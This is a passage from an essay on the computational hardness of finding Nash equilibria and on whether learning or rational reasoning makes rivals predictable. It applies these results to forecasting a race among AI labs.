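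Brouwer's theorem offers no fast way to find that point. Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, describes a two-dimensional search on a fine grid, where each point is coloured red, yellow or black depending on the direction in which the function moves it. Where all three colours meet, the function moves neighbouring points in conflicting directions, so a fixed point is probably nearby. The rules for colouring the edge of the square leave only one entrance between red and yellow. A walk that enters there and keeps red on one side and yellow on the other can't leave the square, so it has to end where black meets the other two colours. On a very fine grid, that walk can be extremely long.

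A puzzle called End-of-Line is a simplified version of this search. It consists of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits and two short programs. One program computes a successor for any string, and the other computes a predecessor. An arrow runs from string v to string w if w is the successor of v and v is the predecessor of w. Each string then has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. The string of all zeros has an arrow out and none in, so it is one end of a line. That line must have another end, and the task is to find it or an end of any other line. Checking a single string is easy, but with n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ strings, and a computer that checked a billion per second could take 40 trillion years.

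Computer scientists count an algorithm as fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as the square or cube. Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD in 1991. It contains every problem that a fast algorithm can translate into End-of-Line. A problem in the class is PPAD-complete if a fast algorithm can also translate End-of-Line into it. A fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would therefore provide a fast way to solve every problem in PPAD.

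Finding an equilibrium does not fit the better-known category of hard problems, NP-complete, because a game always has an equilibrium, whereas NP-complete problems include puzzles that may have no solution. Goldberg explains that if finding an equilibrium were NP-complete, there would be short proofs that unsolvable puzzles have no solution, which few complexity theorists believe. But a planner who wants an equilibrium that guarantees a player a certain payoff does face an NP-complete problem, because such an equilibrium may not exist.

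### Games that carry out a calculation

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, proved that finding an equilibrium of a three-player game is PPAD-complete. To do this, they showed that a game can encode any End-of-Line puzzle, so that finding an equilibrium of the game also finds the end of a line.

The building blocks are small games in which the players' probabilities stand for numbers. Suppose player A plays "yes" with some probability, and the designer wants player C to play yes with the same probability. The designer adds a third player, B, who chooses left or right. Going left earns B 1 if A plays yes, and going right earns B 1 if C plays yes. C earns 1 by playing yes when B goes left, or no when B goes right. If C played yes more often than A, B would always go right, and C would then always play no. If C played yes less often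 than A, B would always go left, and C would then always play yes. Both cases are contradictions, so in every equilibrium C plays yes exactly as often as A. Halving what B earns from A makes C's probability half of A's, and letting B earn from two players on the left makes C's probability the sum of theirs, up to a maximum of 1.

With enough of these gadgets, a designer can build any circuit out of players. The proof turns the End-of-Line puzzle into a continuous function on a cube whose fixed points reveal the ends of lines, then builds a network of gadgets to compute that function. Three players represent the coordinates of the starting point, and the network feeds its result back to them, so they are in equilibrium only if the function returns the same point. The gadget that compares two numbers can give any answer when they are equal, so Daskalakis and colleagues evaluate the function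 at many nearby points and average the results.

The result is a game with many players, who each have two options and interact with only a few others. The last step converts it into a game with three players, each of whom chooses on behalf of a group of the original players. Large extra payoffs, based on the game of matching pennies, make each of the three divide its choices almost evenly among the players it represents.

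The first version of the proof needed four players, and two teams soon reduced that to three. In *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players. Many researchers had expected two-player games to be easier, because some methods for solving them resemble linear programming, which is fast.

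An equilibrium of a two-player game is easy to compute if the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain always equals the other's loss. A purely competitive race between the United States and China would be zero-sum, but the models of the AI race are not, because both sides lose in a catastrophe and both may gain from a joint pause.

Nobody has proved that PPAD problems are hard, but part of the evidence that they are comes from cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) lists results showing that a fast algorithm for PPAD would break assumptions that cryptographers rely on, including the difficulty of the Learning with Errors problem. Anyone who trusts those assumptions therefore has reason to believe that no fast method finds an equilibrium in every game.

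### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

A forecaster may need only an approximate equilibrium. In one with error ε, no player can gain more than ε by switching strategy while the others keep theirs, where payoffs run from 0 to 1.

Chen and colleagues showed that allowing a small error leaves the problem PPAD-complete if the error must shrink in inverse proportion to a power of the number of options. Two-player games with entirely random payoffs are easy to solve, but Chen and colleagues also found that adding slight random noise to the payoffs does not make two-player games easy in general, unless all of PPAD is easy for algorithms that use randomness.

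For a fixed error ε, such as 0.05, a method that Lipton, Markakis and Mehta published in 2003 is much faster than trying everything. If each player draws a large enough sample of options from their equilibrium strategy and then chooses at random from that sample, they do almost as well as with the original strategy. The sample needs only about log n / ε² options, where n is the number available, so the algorithm searches through all samples of that size. This takes roughly n to the power log n / ε² steps, which computer scientists call quasi-polynomial. Ignoring constants and the error term, n to the power log₂ n is about 2,000 for 10 options, 2 × 10¹³ for 100 and 10³⁰ for 1,000.

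Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that for some small fixed error, no algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium substantially faster than N to the power log N, where N is the number of options per player. His proof assumes PPAD-ETH, the hypothesis that the End-of-Line puzzle takes time close to 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the two programs that define it. He translates a puzzle of size n into a game with about N = 2^√n options per player. Since log₂ N is then √n, N to the power log N is 2ⁿ. An algorithm that solved the game much faster than this would therefore solve the puzzle much faster than 2ⁿ, which PPAD-ETH rules out.

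*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, September 2026) shows that the dependence on the error is also close to the best possible when the permitted error shrinks as the game grows. The result assumes PPAD-ETH and a second conjecture, PCP-for-PPAD. Halving the error then roughly quadruples the exponent, and if both conjectures hold, no algorithm can avoid most of that increase.

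The second conjecture concerns circuits in which some gates may fail. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) uses a version in which a circuit may contain loops, and the task is to assign a number to every gate so that the numbers are consistent with each other. The conjecture is that this task remains PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, even if each gate may be slightly off and a fixed share of the gates may be completely wrong. If it is true, it is also hard to find strategies in a game under which *most* players are close to a best response, even if each player has only two options and interacts with three others.

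OpenAI has since proved the conjecture. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) notes that the proof covers the original, more demanding form, in which the translated puzzle can be at most slightly longer than the one it came from. Golowich's bound for games now depends on PPAD-ETH alone. Other results no longer need to assume the conjecture either. For example, Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2026) had assumed it to show that approximate equilibria are PPAD-hard to find in certain markets, even if all buyers have the same budget.

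The error that fast algorithms can guarantee grows with the number of players. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these algorithms can reach an error of about 0.31 with two players and about 0.5 with three. A simple method guarantees 1 − 1/k with k players, which is 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. In October 2026 Deng and colleagues showed that this growth is unavoidable if PPAD-ETH holds, because for every fixed error below 1 there is some number of players at which finding an approximate equilibrium with that error takes quasi-polynomial time. They turn a hard two-player game into a larger one in which the average payoff is always close to zero. Unless the players' strategies reveal an approximate equilibrium of the original game, every player could gain almost 1 by changing its move.

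The number of players at which the problem becomes hard depends on the error, so this does not make every five-player game hard at every error. With five players, for example, an error of 0.8 is easy to reach using the simple method.

Errors of this size are too large for forecasting. In the prisoner's dilemma between two labs, the only equilibrium is for both to race. But a lab that races while the other pauses gains only 2 (12 instead of 10), or 0.17 when payoffs are rescaled from 0–12 to 0–1. Joint pausing is therefore an approximate equilibrium with an error of 0.17, and an algorithm that guarantees an error of at most 0.31 could return it as the solution, even though rational labs would both race. Goldberg cites a result that in three-player games, even an approximate equilibrium with a minute error can be as far as possible from every exact one.

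### After the fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

PPAD-ETH takes its name from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture about a logic problem called 3SAT. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. ETH was the conjecture that any algorithm for 3SAT needs at least 2 to the power εn steps, for some fixed ε above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it with an algorithm. According to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), the exponent in the new running time is proportional to n log log n / √log n. As n grows, this becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n, which refutes ETH, but only extremely slowly.

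The new 3SAT algorithms do not refute PPAD-ETH, for two reasons. First, PPAD-ETH is about End-of-Line, so refuting the corresponding hypothesis about 3SAT does not automatically refute it. A faster algorithm for 3SAT does help with End-of-Line, because one can write the search for the end of a line as a logic puzzle. Second, PPAD-ETH already allows for savings of this size. Its original form requires an exponent of at least n divided by some power of log n, and Deng and colleagues point out that the new algorithms do not reduce the exponent below that. To refute PPAD-ETH, an algorithm would have to reduce the exponent by a factor larger than any power of log n, for example from n to n to the power 0.9. Brunner and colleagues consider it plausible that no algorithm does this even for 3SAT.

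Still, the refutation is a reason to trust PPAD-ETH somewhat less. When Rubinstein defended PPAD-ETH in 2016, one of his reasons was that researchers widely used ETH, its counterpart for NP. The refutation doesn't affect his other reason, which is that an algorithm provably needs exponential time if it can only query the successor and predecessor programs without looking inside them.

### When players know only their own payoffs

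All these results assume somebody has the complete table of payoffs, but in practice each lab knows at most its own. Researchers call a process uncoupled if each player chooses its moves using only its own payoffs and what everyone has done so far.

Another kind of theorem concerns how many bits of information players must exchange to reach an equilibrium when each can compute for as long as it likes between messages. Two-player zero-sum games need very little communication. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, describes a process in which each player favours options that would have done well against the other's past moves. The number of bits exchanged grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of options.

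Other games can require far more communication. Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour showed that the amount needed to reach an exact equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players, and Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein extended the result to approximate equilibria. In Babichenko and Rubinstein's games, each player has two options, and Deng and colleagues report that the bound holds even if a small fixed share of the players may be far from a best response. It also holds if the players use randomness and accept a small chance of failure. The proof starts from the number of queries needed to solve the End-of-Line puzzle, then divides the puzzle's information between the players so that neither side can follow the line alone.

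These bounds don't depend on any unproved assumption. They would hold even if someone found a fast algorithm for all of PPAD, because the obstacle is missing information. They also mean that no uncoupled method of learning from past play can reach an approximate equilibrium quickly in every game. A looser concept, the correlated equilibrium, is easier to compute.

For a handful of labs, however, an exponential bound is small. If n players have two options each, they can announce all their payoffs using n × 2ⁿ numbers. Fifty players would need about 5.6 × 10¹⁶ numbers, but five labs would need only 160, and each lab could send its 32 in a single email.

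It is harder to know whether the labs would tell the truth about their payoffs, as the theorems assume. A lab in the prisoner's dilemma gets 12 if it races while its rival pauses. If it can persuade the rival that it would get only 4, as in the pausing game, the rival may pause, and the lab can then race. Its announcement is no evidence of its real payoff, because it could say the same thing whether or not it was true.

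### Whether the AI race is too large to solve

Daskalakis and colleagues give the main argument for applying these results to real behaviour: "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market." They doubt that groups of rational players are more powerful than computers. An equilibrium is supposed to predict what groups of people do, so if they are right, one that no computer can find is a poor forecast of what labs and governments will do.

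The argument applies only if a computer cannot solve the game. PPAD-completeness is a worst-case result, which means that if PPAD is hard, every fast algorithm fails on some games. The games in the proofs encode circuits with very many gates, and nothing suggests that the payoffs of AI labs have this form.

The size of the game matters even more. Suppose that each of five labs can race, slow down or pause. There are 3⁵ = 243 possible outcomes, each with a payoff for every lab, so the game has 1,215 payoffs. To find every equilibrium without randomisation, a laptop checks at each outcome whether any lab would gain by switching to either of its other two options. That takes 243 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 comparisons, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Mixed equilibria, in which labs can randomise, take longer to find because each lab has seven possible sets of options to randomise over,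 giving 16,807 combinations to examine, but a laptop can handle those too. The table shows how quickly the numbers grow.

| Players | Options each | Outcomes | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Five labs | 3 | 243 | 1,215 |
| Five labs and two governments | 5 | 78,125 | 546,875 |
| Ten players | 10 | 10 billion | 100 billion |

If every combination of moves matters separately, a game with ten players and ten options each has 100 billion payoffs, too many to fit in a laptop's memory. If each player cares only how many others choose each option, not which ones, about 4.9 million payoffs are enough. Goldberg calls such games anonymous, and fast algorithms can find approximate equilibria for them as long as the number of options stays fixed. The pausing game with five labs is an extreme case, since three payoffs (10, 4 and 0) describe all of it.

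Labs also move more than once, so each has far more than three plans to choose from. Over two quarters, a complete plan consists of a lab's first move and its reply to each of the 243 possible first-quarter outcomes. There are 3²⁴⁴ such plans, or about 10¹¹⁶. A planner doesn't have to list them if the labs see each other's first moves. The planner can solve the 243 possible second-quarter games and use their results as payoffs in the first quarter, for a total of 244 small games. Over four quarters, the total rises to about 14 million, or about 20,000 if only each lab's accumulated progress matters and the three options are speeds of 0, ½ and 1. If labs can't see each other's moves in time, this shortcut fails and the huge number of plans becomes an obstacle.

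Races have another useful structure when they are supermodular games, in which one player's increase in effort makes the others want to increase theirs. Batziou and colleagues showed in November 2026 that, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold, no algorithm finds equilibria quickly in all such games as the number of players grows. But a simple procedure works when there are few players. Suppose five labs each choose one of 100 speeds. They all start at the slowest, and each repeatedly moves to its best response, choosing the slowest if several are equally good. Because faster rivals never make a lab want to slow down, speeds only go up, and the process must stop at an equilibrium after at most 5 × 99 = 495 increases.

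So the laptop argument gives no reason either to reject or to believe equilibrium forecasts for a race among a few labs. Roughgarden warns that a fast algorithm does not show that independent players will reach an equilibrium, because algorithms such as linear programming do not resemble how people decide. He adds that having several equilibria limits the concept's predictive power, however easy they are to compute. The two-lab pausing game is easy to solve, but it has three equilibria, and solving it does not show which one to expect.

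### Unknown payoffs

To fill in the 1,215 numbers for five labs, a planner would have to estimate, for instance, how good it would be for Google if OpenAI and xAI raced, Anthropic paused and Meta slowed down. That depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much Google's leaders value winning, which even they may not know.

Suppose every estimated payoff is within δ of the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. In an equilibrium of the estimated game, no player appears to gain by changing its move. But the true payoff from the new move may be δ higher than estimated, and the true payoff from the old one δ lower, so the player could gain up to 2δ by switching. An exact equilibrium of the estimated game is therefore only guaranteed to be an approximate equilibrium of the real one, with an error of up to 2δ.

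If payoffs are uncertain by 0.15, which would be optimistic for the value of AGI or the harm from a catastrophe, the error is guaranteed only to be at most 0.3. Fast algorithms have about the same guarantee in two-player games of any size when the payoffs are known exactly. For a planner with such rough estimates, unlimited computing power would remove the error from computation but not the larger error from uncertain payoffs.

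A single wrong payoff can change the forecast. In the RAND model of the United States and China, this can happen when the estimated cost of acceleration is close to the cutoff of 16. Rechecking the calculation would not reveal the mistake.

Unknown payoffs remain a tighter limit than computation when more players are added, because the table of payoffs grows along with the computation. At one estimate per second, filling in 100 billion payoffs would take more than 3,000 years. Computation could become the tighter limit in a game between two governments with thousands of detailed options each, if a reliable formula supplied the payoffs. Even then, the Lemke–Howson algorithm for two-player games usually seems to be efficient in practice, according to Daskalakis and colleagues, although it takes exponential time in the worst case. In the race among today's labs, unknown payoffs limit prediction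 much more than computation does, and a planner would gain more from learning how bad a rival's leaders think a catastrophe would be for them than from a faster way to solve the game.

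## Whether repeated play makes rivals predictable

Labs that cannot calculate an equilibrium might still reach one through experience. They compete over many rounds, see some of what their rivals do, and can change course when a choice turns out badly. As Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) note in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, people often defend the Nash equilibrium by saying that "the players will eventually get there." If so, a planner could wait for rivals to settle into an equilibrium instead of calculating it. Researchers have studied this idea both for players who adjust to past results and for players who reason perfectly.

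### Learning from past payoffs

The economists Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho devised a widely used model of learning called experience-weighted attraction. Each player keeps a score for every option. In a simplified version, the player updates all the scores after each round and then chooses at random, favouring options with high scores:

- New score = (1 − α) × old score + the payoff the option would have earned this round
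- Probability of an option = e^(β × its score), divided by the sum of the same term over all options

The memory loss α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0.1, a payoff from ten rounds ago counts 35% as much as a new one, and at α = 0.5 it counts 0.1% as much. The intensity of choice β determines how strongly a player favours the option with the higher score. If one of two options leads by one point, the player chooses it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5.

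Suppose both labs in the two-lab pausing game learn this way, in small steps, and start with the same probability of pausing. If α equals β, labs that start by pausing half the time end up pausing almost always, while labs that start at 20% end up pausing about 2% of the time. The starting probability that separates these two outcomes is about 33%. If α is five times β, both labs settle at about 60% wherever they start. This is a fixed point, meaning their strategies no longer change, but it is not a Nash equilibrium. Against a rival that pauses 60% of the time, pausing earns 6 and racing earns 4, so a rational lab would always pause.

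In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) worked out what the rule does in every game with two players and two options each. If players respond quickly to payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma leads to its only equilibrium, and a game like the pausing game leads to one of the two equilibria in which neither player randomises. Learning can fail to reach an equilibrium in games where the best responses go round in a circle. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whoever is losing always wants to switch, so the choices of learning players often cycle or change chaotically. An AI race contains a game like this if a follower wants to work on whatever the leader is working on, and the leader wants to work on something else.

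### Random games with two players and with many

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, gave each of two players 50 options. They drew the payoffs at random from a bell curve and kept them fixed while the players learned. The parameter Γ set the correlation between the two players' payoffs. The game is zero-sum when Γ is −1, and the payoffs are unrelated when Γ is 0.

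Both players usually settled on fixed strategies when the game was close to zero-sum and memories were short, but they often did not when the players' payoffs were unrelated and memories were long. Some of the pairs that didn't settle repeated a cycle. Others played chaotically, so that an option could be very likely for a while and then have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷².

In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) extended the experiment to more players. They again drew the payoffs at random, this time choosing how opposed or aligned the whole group's interests were. The outcomes fall into the regions shown below, although the boundaries are blurred in small games.

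| Players' payoffs | Short memory (high α/β) | Long memory (low α/β) |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed | One fixed point | Chaos, with cycles common near the boundary |
| Aligned | One fixed point | Many fixed points, and the starting point decides between them |

Adding players narrows the range of conditions under which learning settles on a single fixed point. For games with unrelated payoffs and a very large number of options, Sanders and colleagues calculated that learning reliably settles only if α/β is above √(e(p − 1)), where p is the number of players and β is rescaled for the size of the game. The threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 3.3 for five and 4.9 for ten, so going from two players to five doubles the forgetting required for a given β. In zero-sum games, any memory loss is enough for stability with two players, but not with three or more.

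The formula is less reliable for small games. Sanders and colleagues could simulate five-player games only up to about four options per player, and at that size learning settled at lower values of α/β than the formula predicts. Five labs choosing between a few speeds are closer to that game than to one with endless options.

Real people may remember past play long enough for their learning to become chaotic. Galla and Farmer used estimates from laboratory experiments to calculate a ratio α/β of about 0.03, which could put learning in or near the chaotic region unless the game is close to zero-sum. But the estimates varied greatly between games, and the people in those experiments had only a few options.

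When there are many players, their behaviour can stay unstable even if each has few options. *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game* (Chan and Galla, 2026) simulated 100 players who each chose one of two actions and played it against everyone else. With moderately opposed payoffs and no built-in preference for either action, the players settled when α/β was 0.3 but kept fluctuating when it was 0.1. The theoretical threshold was 0.25. Built-in preferences made learning more stable, because a player who strongly favours one action reacts less to the others. For the same reason, a lab that is strongly inclined to race is easier to predict.

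Whether play settles down also depends on who competes directly with whom. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under a closely related learning rule, learning converges if players experiment enough. The amount needed can depend on how many rivals each player faces directly instead of on the total number of players. In a ring of five players, each faces two rivals instead of four, which halves the requirement in one of the paper's conditions. This is of little help in the AI race, because each leading lab competes with all the others.

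### What chaos does to a forecast

A chaotic process can involve no chance and still be unpredictable, because small differences in the starting point keep growing. *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. A large population repeatedly chooses between two routes, each of which gets slower as more people use it. In equilibrium, 40% take the first route. In one case, people fully remember past delays and react strongly to them. If a share x takes the first route today, the share tomorrow is x / (x + (1 − x)e^(35(x − 0.4))).

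The table applies this formula to two populations that start one percentage point apart.

| Day | Share on the first route, starting at 20% | Starting at 21% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 21% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| 3 | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 4 | 22% | 18% |
| 7 | 15% | 31% |
| 10 | 54% | 19% |
| 11 | 1% | 99.7% |

For nine days, both populations seem to follow a rough three-day cycle, and a forecaster who noticed it would predict their choices well. On day 11, almost everyone in one population takes the second route and almost everyone in the other takes the first.

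The gap between the two roughly quadruples every three days, from 1 point to 4 by day 4 and about 17 by day 7. A forecaster who knows the starting share to within 1 point and can tolerate an error of 17 points can therefore forecast six days ahead. Forecasting nine days ahead requires measuring the starting share about four times as precisely, and twelve days requires about sixteen times the precision. A planner whose first estimate is off by 15 points can forecast almost no time ahead. In any chaotic system, better data extends the forecast horizon only slowly, because the error grows exponentially.

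Memory loss can restore predictability here. Bielawski and colleagues show that if people discount each past day by half and react strongly, the population ends up alternating regularly between two states from almost every starting point. It never reaches the equilibrium, but the alternation is easy to forecast.

Chaos also varies in how many dimensions it has, which is roughly the number of quantities an observer must track to describe the motion. Galla and Farmer point out that when there are few dimensions, an observer can search the record for moments that resemble the present and see what followed. Finding a match within a tenth of the range on every dimension takes on the order of 100 past observations for two dimensions and about 10²⁰ for 20. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are unlearnable for this reason, whatever method the players use.

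In both their simulations and those of Sanders and colleagues, chaotic games had calm periods interrupted by bursts of large changes in payoffs. A few quiet years are therefore weak evidence that rivals have settled into an equilibrium.

### Whether a better learning rule would help

Another family of learning rules might do better than experience-weighted attraction, but two theorems limit how much better. The first concerns uncoupled learning, in which a player does not use its rivals' payoffs. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no such dynamics converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one. Some uncoupled players therefore never reach an equilibrium, whereas the communication bounds for such players show that reaching one can take very long.

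In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can be certain to reach an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, if the game has one. Under one rule that works, each player repeats its move if nobody changed moves between the two periods and its own move was a best response, and otherwise picks any option at random. In the two-lab pausing game, this takes about ten rounds on average. With five labs, three options each and a single such equilibrium, it takes about 59,000 rounds, or almost 15,000 years at four rounds a year, because the labs have to hit the right one of 243 outcomes by chance twice in a row.

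*Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes earlier work in which players who anticipate how strategies will change can reach mixed equilibria that ordinary learning cannot.

The second theorem, by Milionis and colleagues, allows players to know everything about each other's payoffs. It covers any rule that changes the players' strategies continuously, without randomness or memory of earlier play. Milionis and colleagues found a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which every such rule fails to reach an equilibrium from some starting points. The game's equilibria form a closed loop, while the space of all strategies has no hole. Their proof uses a version of the fact that continuous motion cannot draw a solid ball onto a ring without leaving some points behind.

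That game is unusual, because changing its payoffs slightly destroys the loop. For games without such coincidences, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that converges, but the only method they know for specifying it takes exponential time, unless PPAD problems turn out to be easy. They also show that in a family of games near the original one, no rule of this type converges even to approximate equilibria with an error of up to about 0.09.

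Players who never reach an equilibrium may still be predictable, like the population that alternated between the two routes. But a planner who uses the equilibrium as a forecast needs some reason to think that learning leads to it in that game.

Learning through repeated play can lead players to an equilibrium in several kinds of game. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) lists two-player zero-sum games, two-player games in which one side has only two options, and potential games, where a single common measure captures everyone's incentives. Pangallo and colleagues add games that players can solve by repeatedly discarding options that are worse whatever the others do, and supermodular games, such as races in which faster rivals make each lab want to go faster. When a supermodular game has several equilibria, learning is only guaranteed to end up somewhere between the slowest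 and the fastest, so a planner can predict only a range of speeds.

Even these guarantees usually come with conditions on how players learn. The two-route game is a potential game, but it still became chaotic because people reacted too strongly. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) points out that the standard proofs of convergence for large populations assume people respond less and less to delays as the population grows. The paper also examines coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker standard that joint play meets when no player would have done better by sticking to one fixed option. Some learning rules meet this standard while playing only options that are worse than another option whatever the rivals do. A forecast that relies on it may therefore include moves that no sensible player would make.

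### When both players are perfectly rational

A clever player would notice the cycles that simple learning produces and exploit them. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young ask whether two players who reason perfectly could learn to predict each other. Their example is a daily game of matching pennies. If the coins match, player B gives player A a prize, and if they differ, A gives B one. When the prize is always a dollar, both know that the only equilibrium is for each to play heads half the time. Each player then knows the probability that the other will play heads but can't predict the other's next move.

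Foster and Young then change the prizes. If both players show heads, A gets an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, A gets a milkshake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, B gets a coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, B gets a bag of chips. Each player's tastes stay the same from day to day, but neither knows the other's. For now, suppose that both care only about today's result.

After ten days, B seems to be alternating, so A predicts tails. Since A wants to match, A will certainly play tails. But if B also predicts well, she expects tails from A and plays heads, so A's prediction fails because A acted on it. Any pair of forecasts that leads both players to a definite move fails in the same way, since one player would want to change moves. Both can predict well only if at least one of them intends to randomise.

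A rational player randomises only when both options are worth the same to her. Suppose B values the chips at 1.2 and the coke at 1, while buying the cone costs her 1 and buying the shake costs her 0.9. She is indifferent only if she thinks A will play heads with probability 21/41, or about 0.512. She will certainly play heads if she puts that probability at 0.51, and tails if she puts it at 0.52.

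Her forecast is very unlikely to be exactly 21/41. It depends on her initial beliefs and the record of play, and after any given number of days only finitely many records, and so finitely many forecasts, are possible. B's tastes can't have shaped how she forecasts A's behaviour, because A doesn't know them. If those tastes could have been any numbers within a range, the probability that one of the possible forecasts makes her exactly indifferent is zero. So on any given day, at least one player is predicting badly.

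Foster and Young prove that repeated play doesn't always make rivals predictable. Their theorem covers two-player games that are nearly zero-sum, with slightly uncertain payoffs, where equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their options. The players may start with any beliefs and use any method of learning from each other's moves. With probability one, at least one of them never learns to predict the other, and play never stays close to a Nash equilibrium. A player counts as learning to predict if the average squared error in its forecast probabilities shrinks to zero, which still allows occasional mistakes.

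In the proof, Foster and Young suppose that both players predict well. Neither can expect to gain much, because the game is nearly zero-sum and each can avoid large losses by flipping a coin. If one player leaned heavily towards heads, the other would foresee it and profit, so both must keep randomising for many rounds. But this again requires the players to be exactly indifferent, now between long-term plans, and almost no payoffs make them so.

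The argument depends on this exactness. Someone who flips a coin whenever two options are *nearly* equal is not perfectly rational in Foster and Young's sense, but her rivals may still predict her probabilities well. Their theorem therefore does not show that people who are slightly less than perfectly rational are unpredictable.

### The grain of truth

An earlier theorem seems to show the opposite. As Foster and Young describe it, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that rational players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth". This means each player gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use.

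Suppose a rival follows a strategy that determines which of two moves it makes each round. A planner gives this strategy a 1% chance of being the true one, and a 99% chance that the rival is flipping a coin. Each round the planner observes doubles the odds in favour of the true strategy. After ten rounds the odds have gone from 1:99 to 1,024:99, and the planner is 91% sure. With an initial probability of one in a million, it takes 23 rounds to become about 89% sure. If the initial probability is zero, no amount of evidence will raise it.

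The economist John Nachbar objected that rational players may find this condition very hard to meet. Suppose that A and B each think the other plays heads with some fixed but unknown probability, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Each player's best response is almost always a definite move, which switches between heads and tails depending on earlier play. Neither player is therefore using a fixed probability, so each player's initial beliefs exclude the other's real strategy. Adding more strategies to the beliefs also changes the best responses, and Nachbar argues that in games like this it is hard to find any plausible set of beliefs that includes the best responses to it.

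The two theorems are consistent because Kalai and Lehrer assume that the true strategy is among those a player considers possible. A planner relying on their result therefore has to list a rival's possible strategies, including any the rival might adopt because it is studying the planner.

### What an outside observer can predict

Foster and Young stress that their theorem concerns the players themselves. An observer may still find regular averages in their play. In fictitious play, a simple learning method, each player in a game of matching pennies assumes that the rival will choose heads as often as it has so far, and chooses the best response. The long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach the equilibrium, although the players may never randomise or learn to predict the next move.

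The two-route game shows the same contrast. Over the first twelve days, the share on the first route averages about 42% in one population and 40% in the other. In the long run, it averages exactly 40%. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to large and diverse populations. It proves that the average over time can converge even when behaviour is chaotic and the chaos leaves everyone worse off.

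It is also easier to predict the average behavior of many possible opponents than the behavior of one. Foster and Young consider players who correctly forecast how opponents with the same record would behave on average, across all the tastes they might have. These forecasts still fail for almost every particular opponent. An insurer or regulator that deals with many firms could use such averages, but a lab deciding whether to pause next month needs to know what its particular rivals will do.

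### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether a public forecast could still come true after people reacted to it. They found that it could if the reaction was continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast produced only a small change in behaviour. Their proof uses the same kind of fixed-point argument that Nash used to show that equilibria exist.

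Suppose a forecaster announces that a share p of labs will pause. Some labs see an opportunity when others hold back, so the share that then pauses is 0.9 − 0.6p. If she announces 80%, only 42% pause. If she announces 42%, about 65% pause. But if she announces 56.25%, exactly that share pauses. She can find this number only if she knows how the labs will react.

When a forecast encourages people to do what it predicts, more than one forecast can come true. Suppose labs respond to a public forecast as they responded to experience in the pausing game with α equal to β. Then a forecast that each lab will pause with probability 99.7% would be correct, and so would a forecast of about 2%. The forecaster's announcement therefore helps determine which equilibrium the labs reach.

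If reactions jump, there may be no public forecast that comes true. Suppose every lab races when the forecast share of labs pausing is above 40%, and pauses when it is 40% or less. A forecast above 40% then leads no lab to pause, and any other forecast leads every lab to pause, so every forecast is wrong. Foster and Young's players react this way, since a tiny change in B's forecast switches her from certainly playing heads to certainly playing tails. In a large group with varied preferences, members switch at different points, so the overall reaction can be smooth. A forecast about a whole industry can therefore stay accurate after publication more easily than a forecast about one lab.

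### Which results apply to AI labs

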